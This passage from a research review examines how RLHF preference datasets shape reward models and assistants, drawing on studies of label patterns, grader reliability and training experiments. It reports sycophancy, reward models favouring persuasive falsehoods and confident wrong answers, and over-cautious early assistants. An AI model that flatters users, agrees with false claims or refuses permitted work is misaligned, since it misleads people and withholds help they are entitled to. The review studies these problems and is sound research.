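One likely reason is that the method uses only the replies, not the prompt or any earlier conversation. When the researchers let embeddings of the prompt and reply interact, prediction improved more on HH-RLHF than on average. Leaving out the context is a limitation for multi-turn data because the same question from an assistant can be welcome at the first turn and annoying at the third, when the user has already answered it.

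### Habits that win in one dataset and lose in another

The table gives some of the larger or more telling results.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
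| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
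| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

Arena and HH-RLHF differ on harmful requests partly because their annotators had different jobs. An Arena visitor who asks for a sexual story usually wants one, and votes for the model that writes it. In the harmless part of HH-RLHF, red-teamers picked the worse reply and the labels reverse their picks, so the 14-point loss doesn't show that they preferred safe answers.

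Still, a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusing. Movva and colleagues traced the Arena pattern to individual pairs and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them.

GPT-5 mini judged 10,000 pairs from each dataset so that the same habits could be compared across them. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants strongly disliked it. Reddit voters favoured replies that criticised and pointed out harms, but Community Alignment's annotators marked such replies down.

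The result on clarifying questions is relevant to what Shani and colleagues suspect, that annotators undervalue questions when they can't see where they lead. The seven-point disadvantage is mild, since an assistant that asks the Glasgow tenant where she lives would still beat one that gives immediate advice about 46 or 47 times in 100. Other features in HH-RLHF make the penalty look milder still. Replies with specific details, including well-aimed questions, gained 6 points, while asking the user "why" and avoiding a generic "tell me more" each gained 4. The crowdworkers seem to have disliked questions that replaced an answer more than questions in general. On Reddit, replies that didn't ask a follow-up question lost 9 points.

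Some annotators may also prefer the opposite of what the average suggests. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to prose overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred prose. No other feature they studied divided individual annotators as much. Reactions to sustainability and to spiritual reflections varied with the annotators' politics.

### Correlation and cause

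All these figures are correlations, which can be misleading. The pairs in Community Alignment suggest that its 34-point penalty for sustainability probably arose because annotators rejected replies that missed the point. The dataset's replies express deliberately diverse values, so some raised concerns that had nothing to do with the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and was told to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable-powered hosting. It is unlikely that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or on the left.

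A reward model may not make that distinction. It could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in an answer about home insulation. Movva and colleagues note that a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it. A correlation can therefore be a useful warning about what a model might learn, even if it is poor evidence of what annotators value.

Some labels may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a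 100-point scale. Removing any annotators can tip a close vote, so inconsistency may not explain every change. But they also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, in which case collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out.

### The claim that annotators reward agreement

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or validating a user who needs correction or a qualification. Several writers had suspected that it comes from human feedback, since people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the labels, and later work usually attributes the claim to them.

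They took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if neither did. They then estimated a weight α for each feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply the workers chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. The paper concludes only that the data "somewhat" rewards matching the user, which is a weaker claim than that people train models to flatter them.

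The 23 features together predicted 71 per cent of choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Movva and colleagues' features, by contrast, performed poorly on HH-RLHF. This may be because the two studies used different parts of the dataset and different measures of success. It may also be because GPT-4 read the user's message and rated broad qualities such as truthfulness, so its ratings may already reflect much of its own opinion about which reply was better.

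The equation also has no term for whether the user was right. It gives truthfulness its own weight, so the estimate for matching beliefs compares replies that GPT-4 rated equally truthful. This partly answers the objection, but the estimate still averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user's message implies something false and the reply agrees with it, so agreeing with a user who is right never counts, however much annotators like it.

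Sharma and colleagues studied false beliefs separately, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a bare correction, then had a model write a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. To make the persuasive reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time.

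Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were judging somebody else's mistaken belief. Their errors therefore show that people can be persuaded by a well-written falsehood, which is different from enjoying agreement. Having outsiders judge a conversation, as Lambert suggests, might reduce the influence of flattery, but it would not prevent these errors.

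*ELEPHANT* (2025) studies a softer kind of sycophancy in 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM and the rest from UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena website. Preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used less direct language than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is closer to agreeing with a mistake. Sympathy is often appropriate when someone asks for advice, so a preference for it is weak evidence of a preference for flattery. People often accept the user's framing too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that crowdworkers did so in more than 60 per cent of the replies they wrote for the ELEPHANT benchmark.

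### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit that tries to account for whether the user was right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated how far each reply went along with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

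Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable reply wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
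| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. They disagree with Sharma and colleagues about when agreement wins, but hardly at all about the size of the effect. The more agreeable reply's 59 per cent win rate in HH-RLHF is close to the 56 per cent that Sharma and colleagues give as the limit for any one feature, and the lower figure comes from an analysis that held other features constant.

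The next table therefore splits the margin by kind of claim. The grader found too few unsupported claims about the self in HH-RLHF and Arena to report a result.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
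| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few | too few | −7.7 |

HH-RLHF looks mostly reassuring. Its labels strongly favour agreement when the user is right about the facts, and do so much less when the user makes an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena looks worse because its labels favour the more agreeable reply most when the assistant should have pushed back. If the tenant wrote that her landlord deserved to have his car damaged, Arena's labels would tend to favour the reply that took her side, while Community Alignment's would be roughly neutral.

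Results for these smaller groups need some caution, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a result for any group with more than 100 pairs, and at that size chance could move a margin by 10 points or more. The difference between +23.4 and −2.3 is probably too large to be due to chance, but −2.3 may not differ from zero.

The preference for agreeable replies also varies with the user's attitude and the stakes. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points. When the claim was valid, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 13.4 points if the user seemed open to criticism and by 21.8 if not. With higher stakes, the margin for the more agreeable reply rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

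Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted replies that agreed when they shouldn't have. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply alone did this in 8.8 per cent of pairs and the other reply alone did it in 6.4 per cent, a gap of 2.3 points before rounding. The gap was 2.0 points in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They treat these small gaps as further evidence against a broad effect.

That seems a little too generous. The gaps are small partly because more than 80 per cent of pairs don't differ in this way, so a model can't learn anything about inappropriate agreement from them. Among the pairs that do differ, the reply that wrongly agreed won 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent on Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, the labels on these pairs do lean towards sycophancy.

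Some of the preference for agreeable replies comes from a preference for accuracy, because annotators also rejected replies that challenged users who were right. On Arena, only the rejected reply made this mistake in 6.3 per cent of pairs, while only the preferred reply made it in 2.2 per cent. That gap is twice as large as the one for undeserved agreement. Votes against wrong corrections raise the measure of agreeableness in the same way as votes for flattery.

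### How far to trust the graders

Most of the measurements in these audits came from language models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a model to judge both whether a claim was valid and whether a reply agreed with it. Judging validity may be harder, particularly for moral claims, because people disagree about what "invalid" means. A grader that agrees too readily could mark a dubious claim as valid and then count the reply's agreement as justified.

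The authors tested the grader on 299 replies that three of them had labelled. In 92 per cent of cases, it matched the majority label on whether the reply agreed inappropriately. In all 24 errors, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the labellers saw none. This would inflate the overall rates, but it should partly cancel when one reply is compared with the other. The test slightly favours the grader because the three authors discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels.

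The main margins also depend on judging which of two replies is more agreeable, and models often disagree about this. When the researchers regraded the pairs from Arena and HH-RLHF with two more models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, any two of the three graders gave the same answer for 54 to 61 per cent of pairs. After allowing for chance, their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect. Many disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie.

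Even so, all three graders found a positive average margin in every dataset:

| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +7.1 | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +9.2 | +9.2 | +3.4 |

Random grading errors would pull the margins towards zero, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than these figures. Shared errors are more worrying, because if all three models tend to rate warm or fluent replies as more agreeable, part of the margin could reflect a preference for warmth or good writing. The overall direction looks fairly secure, but the results for particular kinds of claim are less certain because they come from the main grader alone.

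### Why Community Alignment differs

The near-zero margin in Community Alignment is the best evidence that a preference for agreement isn't inevitable, but its cause is less clear. Seventy per cent of the pairs were ties, perhaps because replies that differ in values can still agree with the user equally. But the more agreeable reply won only 52 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the ties can't fully explain the small margin.

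Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters. Arena voters may pick whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment asked annotators from five countries to start conversations about their values. Language seems less important, since the margin was only 0.7 points among the English conversations. Three of the study's authors also helped build Community Alignment, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

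The dataset has this problem too. When the user made a false factual claim, annotators in the United States favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points, though that figure comes from 375 pairs drawn from only about 125 conversations. For contested claims about the user's own character or abilities, the same annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 14.2 points.

In all three datasets, most judgements come from people rating replies to their own messages, so the audit can't test whether these people favour agreement more than outsiders would. It also pools opening messages with later turns. Splitting the results by turn could show whether people favour agreement more after defending an opinion for a while.

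An AI judge used in place of human raters can also reward agreement if its instructions favour it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony favoured replies that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They also tested 200 values, chosen partly because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, a model predicted which of two replies a judge who strongly prioritised that value would choose in 20 situations. It predicted the sycophantic reply 80 per cent of the time on average, with 90 per cent for empathy and 55 per cent for safety. Because of how the values were chosen, the average doesn't show how often real AI judges reward flattery. But a developer could easily include empathy in a judge's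 instructions without expecting it to favour sycophancy.

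## Whether models take on what their preference data rewards

A pattern in the labels affects users only if the assistant learns it in training. Researchers test this by changing a preference dataset, training a model on each version and comparing the results. Many train only a reward model, because that takes less compute. Its scores show which responses it would reward, but an assistant trained with it may not shift as far towards those responses, because developers usually penalise drift from the starting model. Results for reward models are therefore weaker evidence about users' experience than results for finished assistants.

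### The two halves of HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of their helpful and red-teaming comparisons, ranging from all helpful to all red-teaming in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. These models did worse because the two halves of the data contradict each other. If someone asks how to break into a car, a model trained on the helpful data tends to favour the detailed instructions, but in the red-teaming data, with its reversed labels, the preferred reply is the one that gives less information.

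Training on a mixture largely solved the problem, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions. When the researchers gave red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better.

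If so, contradictory datasets can be mixed safely when the prompt shows which standard applies. Combining HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena would be harder, because Arena voters tend to reject refusals of the same kinds of request. Many mixtures involve no such conflict. Large reward models trained on both HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarization data did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

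The finished assistants showed the same influence. Red-teamers found it much easier to get harmful replies from assistants trained only on helpful data than from those trained on both kinds.

Some of the assistants, however, were too cautious, like the early ones that kept recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the scores of an assistant's replies with the scores of replies in the data. The assistant's replies scored near the top of the data's range on red-teaming prompts but well within it on requests for help, where the assistant still had room to improve.

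Refusing hostile prompts is easier than being helpful. Red-teamers had also continued conversations from the worse reply, so the data contained few good answers that could have outscored a flat refusal. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. An assistant's behaviour can therefore depend on its reinforcement learning prompts as well as on the comparisons used to train its reward model.

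### Relabelling and replacing the data

Movva and colleagues had traced Arena's penalty for refusals to particular pairs, so they could test the effect of changing the labels on those pairs. They first trained a reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the original votes. It was right on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, making the refusal the preferred reply, and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent. Its scores in other areas, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

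Both runs used the same prompts and replies, so this is good evidence that the labels caused much of the problem. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train an assistant.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B separately on each of 14 preference datasets, using the same DPO recipe. The table shows some of the results. The average covers six categories, three of which the table leaves out.

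| Preference data | Comparisons | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
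| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on Arena's votes made the assistant better at following instructions but much less safe, which fits the finding that voters preferred replies that complied. Training on UltraFeedback improved instruction-following more, with no loss of safety, so the trade-off is avoidable. None of the 14 datasets changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

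The training method affected how much the assistant picked up from the preference data. Ivison and colleagues also trained on the 2023 Arena votes with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. The safety score fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as under DPO.

More data did not reliably give better results. HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF's average with about a seventeenth as many comparisons, and UltraFeedback still had the best average when the researchers cut the larger datasets to its size. But StackExchange's gain in truthfulness disappeared at that size, so quantity matters for some datasets.

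Replacing a whole dataset changes the prompts, replies and judges together, so it is hard to tell why one dataset did better. A pair of AlpacaFarm datasets, one labelled by people and the other by GPT-4, comes closest to changing only the judge. Assistants trained on the human and GPT-4 labels averaged 56.2 and 56.9 respectively, although the GPT-4 set was twice as large. On these benchmarks, the choice between human and AI labels seems to have mattered less than the choice of dataset. The benchmarks barely measure political or religious values, on which human and AI judges might differ more.

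### Values missing from the replies

Zhang and colleagues tested such values directly, using two scales from research based on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

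Researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, and choices varied widely within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies nearly always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, the models covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

To measure how such uniform replies affect training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of replies:

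1. Ordinary replies from one model, Llama 3.3 70B.
2. PRISM's original replies from 21 models.
3. Replies from Llama 3.3 70B when asked to write four together that represented diverse values.

A judge based on GPT-4o labelled each set four times, once favouring each end of the two scales. The researchers then tried four methods of steering two Llama assistants towards each value. One method put ten examples in the prompt. The other three trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers.

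All four methods had little effect with either set of ordinary replies, even when the replies came from 21 models. The fine-tuned assistants' replies matched the target value better than the original assistants' only about half the time. This rose to around 70 to 90 per cent with deliberately varied replies, which also helped teach secular-rational and self-expression values, even though the models already favoured them.

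Ordinary sampling failed because the replies seldom expressed the target value. On a separate set of everyday prompts, only 15 per cent of groups of four ordinary replies included one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that expressed survival values. Asking for diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. When no reply expresses the target value, the judge must still pick one, so its label reflects small or irrelevant differences.

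These tests used finished assistants, but the same judge, GPT-4o, chose the training labels and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, so that its errors would affect every set of replies and any difference in results would come from the replies themselves. The high win rates therefore show only that the assistants learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional, which people might not recognise as such. In a check on 120 comparisons, GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time on the traditional scale and 78 per cent on the survival scale. It also applied one value consistently throughout each dataset, whereas real annotators would disagree with one another and probably teach an assistant less clearly.

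### Confidence and hedging

Annotators can also teach models habits that nobody intended. In HH-RLHF, annotators tend to reject replies that express uncertainty or deflect, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces a similar preference from annotators to trained models. It counts phrases that signal confidence, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that signal doubt, such as "I think". Base models and models trained only to follow instructions expressed doubt more often than confidence, while models that had also learned from human feedback did the opposite.

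A reward model's scores suggest a likely reason. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Human annotators also disfavoured hedging, though they did not particularly reward expressions of confidence.

These results are consistent with each other, but they don't come from an experiment on the data. The assistants had been trained in different ways. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on refusals and trained again, but this study did not do the same for hedged replies. Some of the penalty for hedging may also be deserved, since a reply that hedges about something simple is less useful.

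A penalty for hedging is harder to defend when the answer is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models and argues that they should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. Every model tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A debiasing method greatly reduced the bias in all the models, so developers can correct a reward model without collecting new labels.

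### Random errors and consistent ones

Although reversing 1,000 labels can change a reward model so much, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that ordinary mistakes by annotators are not disastrous. They reversed labels at random in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

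Random labelling errors don't consistently favour one kind of reply, so they usually weaken a majority preference without reversing it. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer a certain kind of reply, and then 30 per cent of all labels are reversed at random. The share favouring that kind of reply becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. This is still a majority, so a model can learn the right preference but will be less sure of it. As Shen and colleagues added noise, their reward models' predictions moved towards 50 per cent. Movva and colleagues instead reversed labels that shared a pattern, and this changed which reply won, as a bias shared by many annotators can.

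The claim that performance held up is somewhat overstated for HH-RLHF. With 30 per cent of its labels reversed, one 7-billion-parameter reward model kept 79 per cent of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy was 70 per cent, it fell to about 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. Models trained on the other datasets mostly kept more of their accuracy, and those trained on UltraFeedback kept 93 to 95 per cent of their best.

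Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of data. On RewardBench, more examples often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. PKU-SafeRLHF led on safety at every size, and 10,000 of its examples did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback did best on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning. As with finished assistants, what a dataset contained often mattered more than its size.

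Their third test appears to conflict with the work on values. Pairs selected because their two replies were less alike in meaning helped mainly the smallest reward model, compared with random pairs. But the measure covered any difference in meaning, so two replies about a holiday could score as very different even if both ignored religion. The test also measured only how well the models predicted other labels from the same dataset.

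### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit its training labels without learning the reasons behind them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using PRISM and part of Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model 25 times for each dataset, leaving out a different group of annotators each time. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 runs.

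They measured memorisation as the average probability that the model gave the right answer when it had trained on a pair, minus the same probability when it had not. If the probability is 0.9 with the pair and 0.6 without it, memorisation is 0.3. A low value means that the model either could predict the answer without training on the pair or failed to learn it.

Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that predicted these results, and found three patterns:

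- The models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one reply. These should be the easiest to predict from general rules, and the researchers would rather have models memorise close or controversial cases.
- They picked up details of how the data had been collected. In PRISM, they learned to recognise the style of particular language models. In Community Alignment, they behaved differently on annotators with less education, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment.
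- They relied too much on simple signs of quality. They predicted well when people chose the longer reply or the one that complied with a request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a short reply or a refusal.

Because of the second pattern, a reward model can predict PRISM's labels accurately by recognising replies from a popular chatbot, even if it has learned little about why people like them. Such a model would be less useful for judging two replies from the same assistant, as reinforcement learning often requires.

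Sycophancy had little overall effect on the results, but the models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred reply accepted the user's framing of a problem. They had therefore not simply learned that people prefer replies that accept the user's framing.

These findings are all associations, and the features explained only 33 to 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation. The researchers did not train assistants, so it is unclear how many of these shortcuts would affect the responses users read.

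### What base models contribute

Some of a reward model's values may come from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever.

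Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", which psychologists group under agency, while those built from Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love", which belong to communion. In one case, where the same developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

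Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any reward training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". They also trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. They report that the difference was repeatable and durable, even when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

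The effect is moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Llama-based model still included more communion words than agency words (3.7 against 2.3). In earlier work by the same group, the choice of base model was linked to 27 per cent of the variation in how reward models ranked words, so preference data could still have a large influence. Movva and colleagues also say it is unclear how far results from one-word answers apply to ordinary requests. For example, a reward model that scores the word "freedom" highly may not score career advice any differently.

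Bai and colleagues measured how strongly finished assistants associated occupations with men or women, and the results closely followed those of the language models the assistants were built from. Training on HH-RLHF made the assistants speak more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but it was harder to tell whether differences between the groups had changed.

### What earlier training contributes

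Supervised fine-tuning may also settle an assistant's opinions before preference tuning begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models' opinions changed early in fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made the same model 15 points more supportive. Later preference tuning on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed the models' opinions much less.

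Bhatia and colleagues call these later changes minimal, and most of their results fit that description. But on climate change, tuning with UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under another method, SimPO. These increases are smaller than the largest change from fine-tuning, but users could notice them.

The researchers suspected that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets were too similar in the opinions they expressed. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained the models once with the supportive replies labelled as better and once with the labels reversed.

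DPO now changed the model's opinions substantially. It strongly reinforced a view the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way to the opposite view. SimPO had a smaller effect. PPO had almost none under its usual penalty for drift, but changed opinions more when the penalty was weaker.

This counts against the idea that preference data always sets an assistant's values, but it supports the argument that replies must differ on a value before an assistant can learn it. It also fits the safety results. Arena's replies differ in whether they refuse, so an assistant can learn about refusing from the votes even if it learns little about immigration from the same data. Fine-tuning may matter more for safety too, since Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post that reports a similar pattern there.

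In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the balance of opinions more precisely. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. From these they built 11 datasets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning first for every model and then DPO, GRPO or both for some.

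All the training methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data when models answered reworded training questions. If 70 per cent of the examples favoured Democrats, for instance, the model sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering, and when GRPO was the last stage. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

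Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed it, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it had started, and could bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when the other side had a clear majority in the data. Some combinations that included GRPO failed with every data mixture. A developer who balances only the preference data may therefore keep a bias from an earlier stage.

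Opinions also spread through data that didn't mention them. The researchers had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings of the models that wrote their training data. This experiment used fine-tuning rather than comparisons, but it gives developers a reason to check the values of any model that writes replies for them, even when the prompts seem neutral.

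Both experiments tested trained models, not just reward models, but their questions were far from ordinary use. Liu and colleagues asked models to give the number of a survey option, and their main models had no general training as assistants. A model that picks the Democratic answer in a survey may not argue for that position when someone asks for help with an essay.

### Whether the number of turns changes values

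None of the studies cited here varies the number of turns in the training data and then measures the values a model learns. Zhang and colleagues used only PRISM's opening turns, and the other two studies of opinions asked single-message questions. The 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared differ in number of turns, but also in almost everything else.

Arena and UltraFeedback both consist mainly of single-turn comparisons, yet the assistants trained on them differed by up to 34 points in safety. Features of the data other than the number of turns must explain most of that gap. The number of turns could still matter when an opinion develops over several messages.

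Community Alignment would be better suited than PRISM to isolating that effect by comparing opening turns with later ones, because all its replies come from one model. In PRISM, only the opening turns compare replies from different models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did worse when both replies came from the same model, apparently because they could no longer rely on recognising which model wrote each reply. A difference between PRISM's early and late turns could therefore have nothing to do with conversation.

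Graf and colleagues' method of shortening conversations could provide a fairer test. Researchers could train one assistant on full conversations and another on only the final messages from those conversations. The same people would need to judge the replies in each version separately, since the better reply may change without the history. Researchers could then test both assistants on the same false claim, once in an opening message and once after a user has defended it for several turns.
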